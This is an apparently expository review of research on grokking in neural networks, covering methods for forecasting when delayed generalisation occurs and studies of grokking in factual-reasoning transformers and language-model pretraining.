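The best-known method for predicting whether a run will grok comes from *Predicting Grokking Long Before It Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). It treats oscillations in the loss early in training as a sign that the network will grok later. The prediction is yes or no, with no estimate of the delay. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, uses the oscillations as a baseline and criticises the literature on early warnings, including this method, for never scoring its signals as forecasts. Scoring them would include measuring the false-alarm rate on runs in which the predicted event never happens. Other work identifies stages of training from the shape of the loss landscape (how the loss changes as the weights move), but according to Howe, it does so only in hindsight.

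Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, propose a threshold instead. They record the activity in a network's last hidden layer on many questions and measure how widely its variation is spread. If a share $p_k$ of the variance lies in direction $k$, out of $d$ directions, the normalised spectral entropy is

$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_k p_k \log p_k}{\log d}$$

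The measure is 1 if the activity varies equally in all directions and 0 if it varies in only one. In a layer of 128 neurons, equal variation in 19 directions would give a value of about 0.61.

In ten transformer runs on modular arithmetic, the entropy fell below 0.609 an average of 1,020 steps before test accuracy reached 99%. All ten runs grokked, so they can't show how often the entropy falls in runs that don't grok. The same paper reports that the entropy also fell in simpler networks without attention, which did not grok, so a threshold of 0.609 would have given a false alarm there. The threshold also depends on the task. It was 0.655 on $S_5$, and finding it for a new task requires runs that have already grokked.

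Truong and colleagues argue that low entropy is necessary but not sufficient for grokking in their transformers. When they kept entropy high by mixing the network's internal representations, grokking came about 5,000 steps later. When they also matched the size of the weights to ordinary runs, the delay grew to about 8,300 steps, so weight size can't explain the longer delay. The experiment doesn't show that entropy caused it, because mixing representations could disrupt a generalising circuit in other ways too.

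A third check uses only the size of the weights. Let $V$ be the sum of the squared weights. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* suggests that grokking is unlikely if $V$ at the memorisation step is no more than twice the level at which it will settle. Unlike most of the work in this area, the paper includes many runs that did not grok, because it varied weight decay over a wide range:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average $V$ at memorisation | Average $V$ afterwards |
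|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | 14,808 | 15,060 |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 6,225 | 568 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 599 | 602 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | 232 |

The rule sorts the settings well when applied to these averages, missing only the three runs that grokked with a weight decay of 2. But the values in the last column come from late in training, so anyone making a forecast at the memorisation step has to estimate them.

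The second row probably also shows slow runs, not failed ones. At the rate of decrease the paper measures, $V$ would fall from 14,686 to about 11,900 in the 15,000 steps these runs were given, which is almost exactly where they ended. They would have needed roughly 140,000 steps to reach the level of the successful runs in the third row. The paper attributes their failure to the lack of a gap between the two columns, but the gap is small only because training stopped.

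### Predicting the delay from the size of the weights

The idea behind the delay formulas is that weight decay works like a clock. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, each step multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, and therefore multiplies $V$ by about $1-2\eta\lambda$. If nothing else moved the weights, $V$ would shrink exponentially. Suppose the network groks when $V$ has fallen from its value at memorisation, $V_{\text{mem}}$, to some threshold $V_\star$. The wait would then be

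$$\frac{1}{2\eta\lambda}\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}$$

where log is the natural logarithm. Doubling the weight decay halves the wait, while doubling $V_{\text{mem}}$ only adds a fixed number of steps.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, found that under the AdamW optimiser $V$ shrinks about four times more slowly than this. They correct for it with a measured constant $\kappa$:

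$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}$$

"First passage" means the first time a quantity crosses a threshold. $V_{\text{mem}}$ is available from the network at the memorisation step, but the other two constants require runs that have already grokked. $\kappa$ comes from how fast $V$ shrank between memorisation and grokking, and $V_\star$ is the value of $V$ when test accuracy passed 50%. Truong and colleagues obtained $\kappa = 0.252$ and $V_\star = 2{,}501$ from ten such runs.

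For a transformer learning addition modulo 97 with a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 and a $V_{\text{mem}}$ of 11,800, the logarithm of 11,800/2,501 is 1.55 and $2\kappa\eta\lambda$ is 0.000504, so the formula gives a delay of about 3,080 steps. Networks with these settings memorised at around step 200 and grokked at around step 3,000, a delay of about 2,800 steps. The agreement is good, but it does not yet test the formula, because the constants came from runs with the same settings.

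For the test, they kept both constants fixed and predicted 46 runs with other settings:

| What differed from the calibration runs | Runs | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate or weight decay | 26 | 17.7% |
| Weight decay, in a network without attention | 8 | 15% to 23% |
| Modulus 89 | 3 | 9.5% |
| Modulus 113 | 3 | 28.0% |
| Modulus 67 | 3 | 45.9% |
| Modulus 53 | 3 | 69.5% |

An error of 17.7% is small for runs whose delays differed by up to a factor of 41. Four of the ten calibration runs already used the network without attention, although the paper presents the second row as transfer to a new architecture. The errors for the smaller moduli show that the constants don't carry over well to smaller tables.

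Much of the formula's accuracy comes from $\eta\lambda$, which the experimenter chooses before training. If we assume only that the grokking step is inversely proportional to $\eta\lambda$, and scale from the 3,000 steps in the example, our predictions miss the median grokking step by about 23% on average across the nine settings in the first row. The formula is somewhat more accurate, even though it predicts individual runs, which are harder to predict than medians. But the improvement is modest given that the formula also uses measurements of the network.

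One reason to expect this is that Truong and colleagues found that $V_\star$ varied from 1,203 to 3,345 between settings, while the ratio of $V_\star$ to $V_{\text{mem}}$ stayed fairly close to 0.195 in the one-layer transformer. If the ratio were exactly constant, its logarithm would be too, and the formula would reduce to about $3.2/(\eta\lambda)$, with no term that depends on the individual run.

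They also tested the formula by intervening in training. At the memorisation step, they shrank all the weights by 10%, which lowers $V$ by 19%. According to the formula, this should make grokking happen about 420 steps earlier. In three runs, the delay lengthened by a median of 80 steps, with a 95% interval from 353 steps shorter to 419 longer. When they held $V$ at its value at memorisation or switched off weight decay, none of the six runs grokked within 30,000 steps.

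Their explanation is that the weights must change direction as well as size. Shrinking every weight by the same factor leaves the direction unchanged. In the six runs that failed, the weights had turned only about 12 degrees since memorisation, compared with about 47 degrees in other runs when they grokked. So $V$ may track the delay in ordinary training because the weights turn while they shrink. Three runs are too few to settle this, but they are a reason not to assume that $V$ causes grokking just because it tracks the delay.

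### Do the delay formulas carry over?

The same four researchers wrote both delay papers and the entropy paper, so agreement among the papers is not independent replication. The two delay papers also don't fully agree. Like the first-passage paper, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* divides the logarithm of a ratio by a rate proportional to $\eta\lambda$. But it uses the final value of $V$ in place of $V_\star$, and its rate is $1.41\,\eta\lambda$, almost three times the first-passage formula's $0.504\,\eta\lambda$. One reason the rates differ is that it fits a curve that levels off at a floor, while the first-passage paper fits steady exponential decay. Each rate is therefore usable only with the endpoint from the same paper.

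A direct check is to apply the first-passage constants to the weight-decay experiment from the other paper, which again used addition modulo 97 with a learning rate of 0.001.

| Weight decay | Delay from the first-passage constants | Observed average grokking step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33,300 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 9,300 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 3,600 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 110 | 2,100 |

The last column includes the time to memorise, but this can't explain errors in both directions. The constants probably fail because the two sets of networks reached very different weight sizes on the same task. They need to be recalibrated for each new experimental setup, even when the task is familiar.

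The dependence on learning rate did not replicate well. In the first-passage paper, cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 delayed grokking from about step 3,000 to step 35,600, close to the tenfold increase that the formulas predict for a fixed ratio. In the norm-separation paper, the same cut delayed it from step 1,760 to step 100,350, a 57-fold increase, and one of the five runs at the lower rate did not grok. The inverse dependence on weight decay has better support. Boursier and colleagues derived it, and Schiffman measured something close to it on modular addition.

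The norm-separation paper also tries to forecast the delay for individual runs. The method uses $V$ from the first 100 steps after memorisation to estimate the rate and the final level, then computes the delay from those estimates. Across 60 runs with the same learning rate, weight decay and modulus, 50 of which had an extra equals sign in the input, the mean error was 34.6%. The delays had a standard deviation of only about 19%. If their distribution was roughly bell-shaped, predicting the average delay every time would have given a mean error of about 15%.

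The formula therefore did worse than a forecast that ignores the run. Its forecast was too long in 57 of the 60 runs, so a simple correction would help. But that correction, like the average delay, has to be calculated from runs that have already grokked. Without such runs, the formula could still help someone decide how long to keep training, even though its forecast is typically a third too long.

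The entropy paper forecasts the time remaining before grokking from how far the entropy is above its threshold. It reports a mean error of 4.1% and an average lead of 12,370 steps. But its 95% interval is 6,000 steps either way, so a forecast of 12,000 steps to go would mean anything from 6,000 to 18,000.

### Why a long lead is not a prediction

Sivasankar's study of synchronisation shows most clearly that a signal can come early in every run and still predict very little. In the first version, Sivasankar called synchronisation the earliest available predictor of the generalising circuit, but withdrew that claim after repeating the experiments with more runs and better controls.

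Synchronisation means that many neurons come to use the same block of the group, or the same frequency. For each neuron in one hidden layer, Sivasankar averaged the activity over all questions with the same answer, then found the block that best matched these averages. The synchronisation score is 0 if the neurons agree no more than expected by chance and 1 if they all match the same block. On $S_5$ there are five candidate blocks, so a score of 0.5 means that 60% of the neurons match the same one. A run counts as synchronised once the score reaches 0.5 and stays there for 500 steps.

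Sivasankar trained two-layer transformers on six groups and on multiplication modulo three primes, with 20 seeds per task. On $S_5$, synchronisation came before grokking in all 20 runs. But memorisation came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and its average lead was longer than synchronisation's in every task.

All 20 runs of a task memorised the training data at the same checkpoint (Sivasankar saved one every 100 steps) but grokked at different times, so the time of memorisation doesn't help tell these runs apart. A signal can therefore precede grokking by thousands of steps in every run without helping to predict which run will grok first.

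Synchronisation did little better. Within a task, the runs that synchronised earlier were only slightly more likely to grok earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.18 across all nine tasks (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). These are five of the nine:

| Task | Rank correlation with grokking step | Standard deviation of grokking step | Standard deviation of gap from synchronisation to grokking |
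|---|---|---|---|
| $S_5$ | 0.53 | 1,142 | 1,518 |
| Symmetries of a 16-sided polygon | 0.17 | 3,377 | 3,267 |
| Multiplication modulo 59 | 0.32 | 613 | 1,356 |
| Multiplication modulo 97 | −0.08 | 549 | 1,110 |
| Multiplication modulo 113 | 0.29 | 289 | 1,124 |

For multiplication modulo 97, always predicting the average grokking step gives a typical error of about 550 steps. Waiting for synchronisation inside the network and adding the average gap between synchronisation and grokking gives a typical error of about 1,100. This gap varied more than the grokking step in eight of the nine tasks. A fitted line could give the synchronisation step less weight, but with correlations this low, its predictions would mostly stay close to the average. Even the correlation of 0.53 on $S_5$ is not statistically significant after correcting for testing nine tasks.

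Restricted and excluded loss have the same problem when used as forecasts. They change long before test accuracy does, which is evidence about how the circuit forms, but to predict when a run will grok, they would also have to distinguish runs that grok early from runs that grok late. Sivasankar suggests that a useful predictor must track the decay of the memorising solution as well as the growth of the generalising one. This fits the evidence for masking. Two networks can build the same structure at the same step and still grok at different times if the memorising solution decays more slowly in one of them.

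The absence of a signal does not reliably predict that a run will fail to grok, either. For multiplication, Sivasankar scored the same neurons with the answers listed in different orders. Synchronisation came before grokking in 49 of 60 networks when the answers were in the order that turns multiplication into addition of exponents, but in only 2 when they were in ordinary numerical order. All 60 networks grokked, so treating a flat score in numerical order as a sign of failure would have been wrong almost every time.

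### A signal that does carry some timing information

In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) measures how well a network separates questions with different answers. In the last hidden layer, questions that share an answer form a cluster. The inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR) is the average squared distance between cluster centres divided by the average squared spread within a cluster. Golwala computes it on held-out questions, so memorising the training set does not directly raise it, and flags the run when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

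In eight runs of multiplication modulo 97, the ILDR flag came between steps 3,500 and 4,800, and grokking came between steps 4,200 and 5,900, on average 950 steps after the flag. Adding 950 to each flag step predicts the grokking step with an average error of about 210 steps, compared with 350 for guessing the average grokking step each time. ILDR therefore predicted grokking better than guessing the average, which synchronisation did not, but this result covers only eight runs, and the 950-step lead was calculated from those same runs.

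The forecast also comes late, when about four-fifths of the time to grokking has passed. Its lead time depends heavily on the task. In single runs it was 400 steps for addition, 2,900 for division and 14,800 for $S_5$, so someone training on a new task can't tell from the flag alone how long to wait.

Because ILDR needs held-out questions with known answers, anyone who can compute it can also compute the test loss. Test loss can begin to fall before accuracy rises, so it is the natural baseline for ILDR. Golwala compares ILDR with weight size and a slow-moving average of the gradient, but not with test loss.

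The comparison with weight size also shows how much the threshold affects how far ahead of grokking a signal appears. In the eight runs, weight size fell to 75% of its step-3,000 value only after grokking, 450 steps later on average, and Golwala concludes that the drop is a consequence of grokking. In the first-passage paper, weight size shrinks throughout the delay. A baseline at step 3,000 leaves out any shrinkage before then, and on $S_5$, where the delay is longer, weight size reached Golwala's threshold 12,600 steps before grokking.

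### Counting false alarms

Howe's rules for scoring a forecast make most of the evidence above look thin. A forecaster should be able to raise an alarm only once per run, and the experimenter should report how often it does so in runs where the event never comes. The test needs at least five such runs. Some of them should be runs that cannot succeed, because a run that merely hit its time limit may deserve its alarm. Most of the tests described so far had few failures or none:

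| Test | Runs that grokked | Runs that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy threshold, transformers on modular arithmetic | 10 | 0 |
| First-passage formula on other settings | 46 | 0 |
| Norm-separation forecast at memorisation | 60 | 0 |
| Norm-separation weight-decay sweep | 43 | 37 |
| ILDR with repeated seeds | 8 | 0 |
| Synchronisation | 179 | 1 |

Howe applied the rules to 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. On the digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay, for held-out seeds. It raised no false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure. On new runs, with predictions fixed beforehand, the warning was 18,000 steps.

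Howe then tested the combined forecaster on runs with altered training, including some that held the weights at a fixed size. It failed, and so did weight size alone, whose median warning fell to zero. This is the closest thing to an independent test of whether weight size predicts when a run will grok. It did for ordinary runs, but not when the experimenter controlled the weights directly. A probe of what the network's representation contained still gave warnings of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but was more prone to false alarms.

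On modular arithmetic, no forecaster could keep its false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Runs that had formed the right structure but were blocked from generalising showed stronger signs of progress than successful runs did before grokking. This is a more severe form of the difficulty Sivasankar found, because we can't predict from the structure's presence when, or even whether, it will determine the answers. Another probe, which needed no labels, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but a confirmation test showed that it was mostly detecting which runs Howe had altered.

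### Forecasts that passed a test fixed in advance

Howe's most accurate forecasts concern a phase change in small language models, not grokking. In this phase change, the models learn to continue repeated subsequences, which depends on an attention head that records the previous token. Howe trained 30 transformers with identical settings on an artificial language and raised an alarm when such a head began to form. The models gained the ability a median of 975 steps later, or about 15% of the way through the run.

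The alarms went off in almost the same order as the runs acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs just as well, but only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way. A forecast therefore needs to come well before the change and correlate with its timing. Synchronisation comes early, but it doesn't correlate with when the runs acquire the ability.

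Before training any new runs, Howe then predicted that the ability would arrive between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. It did in all ten runs with a wider network and less repetition in the data, and in nine of ten with a new language. Six control runs that could not acquire the ability produced no alarms.

This rule failed two harder tests. In the first, which used a language where looking at the previous token is useful for other reasons, the alarm went off in all ten runs that could not acquire the ability. Also requiring an early sign of the ability itself at the same time removed all ten false alarms. In the second, Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, and the gap between alarm and ability more than doubled. Predicting that the ability would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step worked better, and was right in all five runs of a further test with a new learning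 rate. That interval is wide, running from step 5,550 to step 6,800 after an alarm at step 5,000.

These tests are stricter than any comparable tests for grokking, but they come from one researcher, who registered the predictions in a personal repository. They also had the advantage of a known component that the final ability needs and that forms shortly before it. The rotation circuit for modular addition has known components too, but when a network groks, the new ability also has to displace memorised answers, and measuring the new circuit alone does not show how long that will take.

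## Do the same conditions hold for factual reasoning and language models?

In modular arithmetic one rule produces every answer, so a network that has learned the rule no longer needs its memorised answers. But no rule gives the year in which a particular person was born, so a network has to remember such facts even after it has learned to reason with them. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers still grok when they have to keep remembering facts.

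### Chaining facts and comparing them

Their composition task requires a network to chain two facts. From "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it should complete "Barack's wife was born in" without writing out the intermediate step. Michelle is the bridge between the two facts.

Wang and colleagues invented the facts to control the network's training data. They gave each of 2,000 entities 20 facts, each linking it to another entity through one of 200 relations such as "wife", for a total of 40,000 basic facts. Every linked entity has 20 facts of its own, so there are 2,000 × 20 × 20 = 800,000 two-step chains, or inferred facts. The training set contained all the basic facts and a random selection of the inferred ones, but 5% of the basic facts were never part of a chain in the training set. We can call these isolated facts, and the rest familiar facts.

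In the main run, the training set had 7.2 inferred facts for every familiar fact. The network had memorised the training set by about step 14,000, when training accuracy passed 99% after about 23 passes through the data. Until then, accuracy on new chains of familiar facts had never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps, or more than 1,100 passes, so this is grokking in the full sense. On chains of isolated facts, however, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

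The comparison task gives each of 1,000 entities a value for 20 attributes, such as age. The network receives an attribute and two entities and has to compare their values, for example by answering whether the first is younger than the second, older, or the same age. It again memorised first and generalised much later, but this time it also succeeded on isolated facts.

### Why only comparison extends to isolated facts

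To find out why, Wang and colleagues traced how information moved through the network's eight layers. They matched intermediate states to the entities they most resembled, and replaced one state at a time with the state from a different question to see whether the final answer changed.

For composition, the lower layers look up the first fact and pass the bridge to the upper layers, which look up a fact about it. Each layer has its own weights, so any fact that comes second in a chain must also be stored in the upper layers. Isolated facts never come second during training, so training doesn't push the network to store them there. The network still found the right bridge for chains of isolated facts, so the failure is in the upper layers. When Wang and colleagues made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, the network generalised to chains of isolated facts, though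 much more slowly than to new chains of facts that had appeared in training chains.

In the comparison task, the lower layers look up both values in parallel and the upper layers only compare them. The network needs only one copy of each fact, and it stores isolated facts in the same place as the others. So how far a network generalises after grokking depends on which layers must store the facts for its solution to work.

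The network can also infer facts missing from its training data. In a harder version of the comparison task, Wang and colleagues left out the isolated values and supplied only some comparisons between them and familiar values. The grokked network correctly answered 99.3% of questions about pairs of missing values, compared with a third for guessing, and it had inferred most of the missing values.

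Part of the composition circuit existed early. When the network had just memorised its training set, the bridge was already present in the middle layers but had very little influence on the answer, so the network was probably recalling whole chains. The circuit then grew slowly during the delay, with the bridge's influence rising smoothly as the upper layers learned the lookup needed to use it.

### Does the ratio matter more than the amount of data?

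Generalisation came sooner when the training set had more inferred facts per basic fact. At a ratio of 18, accuracy on new chains reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting the training set, so there was no delay. Wang and colleagues then held the ratio at 9 and raised the number of entities from 2,000 to 10,000. This gave five times as much data, but the gap between fitting and generalising, measured in passes through the training set, stayed about the same. They conclude that the idea of a critical dataset size should be replaced with that of a critical data distribution.

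Their explanation uses the efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues. A memorising network has to store every basic fact and every inferred fact in the training set, while the composition circuit stores at most two copies of the basic facts.

| Inferred facts per basic fact | Share of possible chains in the training set | Facts to store when memorising, per basic fact | Facts to store in the composition circuit, per basic fact |
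|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 19% | 4.6 | At most 2 |
| 7.2 | 38% | 8.2 | At most 2 |
| 18 | 95% | 19 | At most 2 |

Doubling the number of entities doubles both totals, so the circuit's advantage stays the same, but in modular addition the resources needed for the rule don't grow with the number of examples. The result therefore refines the efficiency theory more than it contradicts it. For a fixed set of basic facts, more data still means a higher ratio and faster generalisation.

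The count explains the speed of generalisation better than it explains a threshold. The upper layers need copies only of facts that come second in a training chain, and there can't be more of these than there are chains. By this count, the composition circuit never has to store more than memorising would, so there is no critical ratio below which the network should memorise instead.

The table also shows that, for composition, the ratio and the share of possible chains in the training set rise together, so these runs can't separate their effects. In the comparison task, the network grokked at a ratio of 7.2, where the training set covered only about 1% of the possible questions. Grokking therefore doesn't always require training on a large share of the possible questions, although the two tasks differ in other ways too.

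Other conditions were the same as in arithmetic. Stronger weight decay sped up generalisation, and larger networks needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same. Giving each entity a two-part name, like a first name and surname, delayed generalisation but did not prevent it.

### Is a grokked network better?

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the long wait for grokking produces a better network than faster training would. The experiments use the composition task and a transformer whose shared weights across layers let it generalise to isolated facts.

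In an ordinary run, the network fitted its training set by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, it learned to find the right bridge consistently for chains of isolated facts, but its answers about these chains became reliable only after about a million steps. He and colleagues then trained another network with extra examples that combined each isolated fact with familiar ones, in both positions. Within 300,000 steps, all of its correct answers went through the right bridge, as they did in the grokked network.

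He and colleagues conclude that a network that groks establishes the path early, using familiar facts, and spends the delay connecting other memorised facts to it, rather than suddenly acquiring a new way of reasoning. The measurements support this. But the faster network had more informative data, so the comparison shows that suitable examples can replace the delay, and a network without them may still need it.

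In another run, the extra examples used isolated facts only in second position. The accuracy curve looked like grokking, but the model did not reach its answers through the right bridge. He and colleagues call this "fake grokking". The usual definition refers only to accuracy, so by that definition this is real grokking with a different solution from the expected one.

They also taught the trained networks 2,000 new facts, alongside some old facts and chains of old facts. The grokked network could soon answer chains in which a new fact came first and an old one second. When the new fact came second, it found the bridge but not the answer. The "fake grokked" network learned the new facts but could not combine them with old ones, even when the new fact came first.

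So a network can answer almost every unseen question about the facts it trained on and still be unable to use a new fact in the same way. Tests on modular addition can't expose this limit, because every number in the test set also appears in the training set. He and colleagues studied only networks with shared weights, and they did not search widely for the conditions that produce "fake grokking".

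### Delayed generalisation in language-model training

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. It usually trains on most of the text only about once, and nobody divides the examples of a skill, such as using the right verb form, into training and test sets. Researchers who look for grokking in pretraining therefore have to decide what counts as memorising and what as generalising.

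Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed near its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each version and tested it on questions about mathematics, code and general knowledge. Scores on groups of questions rose after the loss on similar training texts had levelled off. They call this "local grokking" because different groups of text reached this stage at different times. They report that the model as a whole did not grok.

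This doesn't meet the standard definition, because the texts and the test questions are different tasks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a text can be low before the model has trained on it, so a low loss may already reflect generalisation. They also grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, and a group chosen this way will show a sharp rise at that point even if the overall score improves gradually.

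Their measurements inside the model are more informative. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. After the loss on a set of texts levelled off, the routes for different texts became more alike. The model was still reorganising how it processed these texts, although this does not show that it had memorised them first.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise Li and colleagues for relying on training loss and fine-tuning, and compare examples of the same skill instead. They trained models with 35 to 130 million weights for 2,000 steps and tested whether the models preferred sentences like "Raymond is selling this sketch" to ones like "Raymond is selling this sketches". They divided the examples by whether the key phrase, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches", appeared word for word in the training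 text.

Accuracy reached 80% sooner on examples whose phrases appeared in the text. In the main model, the other examples lagged by 100 to 900 steps for five kinds of grammatical contrast. A sixth kind that met the conditions for the test showed no lag, and Muckatira and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. Randomly dividing the examples into groups of the same sizes did not reproduce the lags.

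Random divisions don't rule out every other explanation. Phrases that appear in ordinary text probably contain more common words, and a model may learn the grammar of common words sooner without memorising any phrase. Muckatira and colleagues reasonably call their result an analogue of grokking, since the models did not first fit a fixed training set almost perfectly and the lag is short compared with the delays in arithmetic.

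Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, look for a delay in a different ability, accuracy on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes. In an image classifier, this accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 steps and almost matched ordinary test accuracy after 200,000. They report a similar late rise in a twelve-layer language model that learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare. They explain that late in training, the network's output becomes smoother around the training examples and changes more sharply near the boundaries between answers.

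They call this delayed robustness and count it as a form of grokking. It doesn't fit the definition used in earlier work, because the network already does well on ordinary unseen examples. The effect also depends on the network's design. Adding batch normalisation, a common component that rescales activity inside a network, removed or greatly delayed the effect in the two kinds of image network they tested.

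### The objection about realism

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* argues that grokking is an edge case with little direct relevance to practical training. Test performance usually follows training performance closely at large scale, and the paper reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings have failed. The delay also tends to shrink as datasets grow, and producing it on ordinary data has typically required unusually large starting weights.

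Humayun and colleagues find grokking in more places partly by extending the term to robustness, so their paper answers this question less directly than its title suggests. Wang and colleagues give a better answer. Their tasks are not arithmetic, and they resemble pretraining in one important way, since a language model also has to remember facts and learn rules for combining them. They accept that their setting is some distance from practice, but argue that researchers need this much control over the data to reach solid conclusions.

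The objection still holds for ordinary language-model training. Wang and colleagues used synthetic facts, and their network saw each example over a thousand times. None of the pretraining studies shows a model that fits a fixed training set, fails for a long time on unseen examples of the same task, and then succeeds. The objection is not an argument against studying grokking, which the same paper describes as a useful extreme case for testing general theories of how networks learn.

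### Could large-scale training remove the delay, or hide it?

Rarely repeated data could remove the delay because it makes memorising less useful. If a text appears only once, memorising it helps the model only with later texts that share some of its content. Each new training text is also one the model hasn't been trained on, so the loss on it is in effect a test loss, and training and test loss cannot diverge. This is why Barak and colleagues' networks had plateaus but mostly no grokking. However, well-known facts and common phrases recur in many texts, so a model could still memorise those before it learns the rule behind them.

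A very large training set can have a similar effect even when the data repeats, because it takes longer to memorise, as in Song and Ye's experiments with larger tables.

Learning many skills at overlapping times could instead hide delays that still occur. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills, starting them at equal intervals over a million steps. It memorises each skill's training examples immediately and groks the skill 50,000 steps later. At step 500,000, it can answer the training questions for 500 skills but unseen questions for only 450, so average training accuracy is 50% and average test accuracy is 45%. For most of training, both averages rise steadily, five points apart. This looks like ordinary learning with slight overfitting, even though test accuracy on each skill jumps suddenly after a long delay.

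Real training has at least some of this overlap. Muckatira and colleagues found that overall training loss fell smoothly while different grammatical skills improved at different times, so an overall curve can hide when a model learns a particular skill. This finding doesn't show that each skill goes through a long period of memorisation.

Researchers have to measure one skill at a time to tell the two possibilities apart. If rare repetition has removed the delay, a model should improve on seen and unseen examples of the skill together. If overlap is hiding the delay, the model should improve on the seen examples first. The lags that Muckatira and colleagues found are weak evidence of hidden delays, subject to the doubt about common words. A better test would be to insert randomly chosen examples of a skill into the training text and vary how often each one appears.
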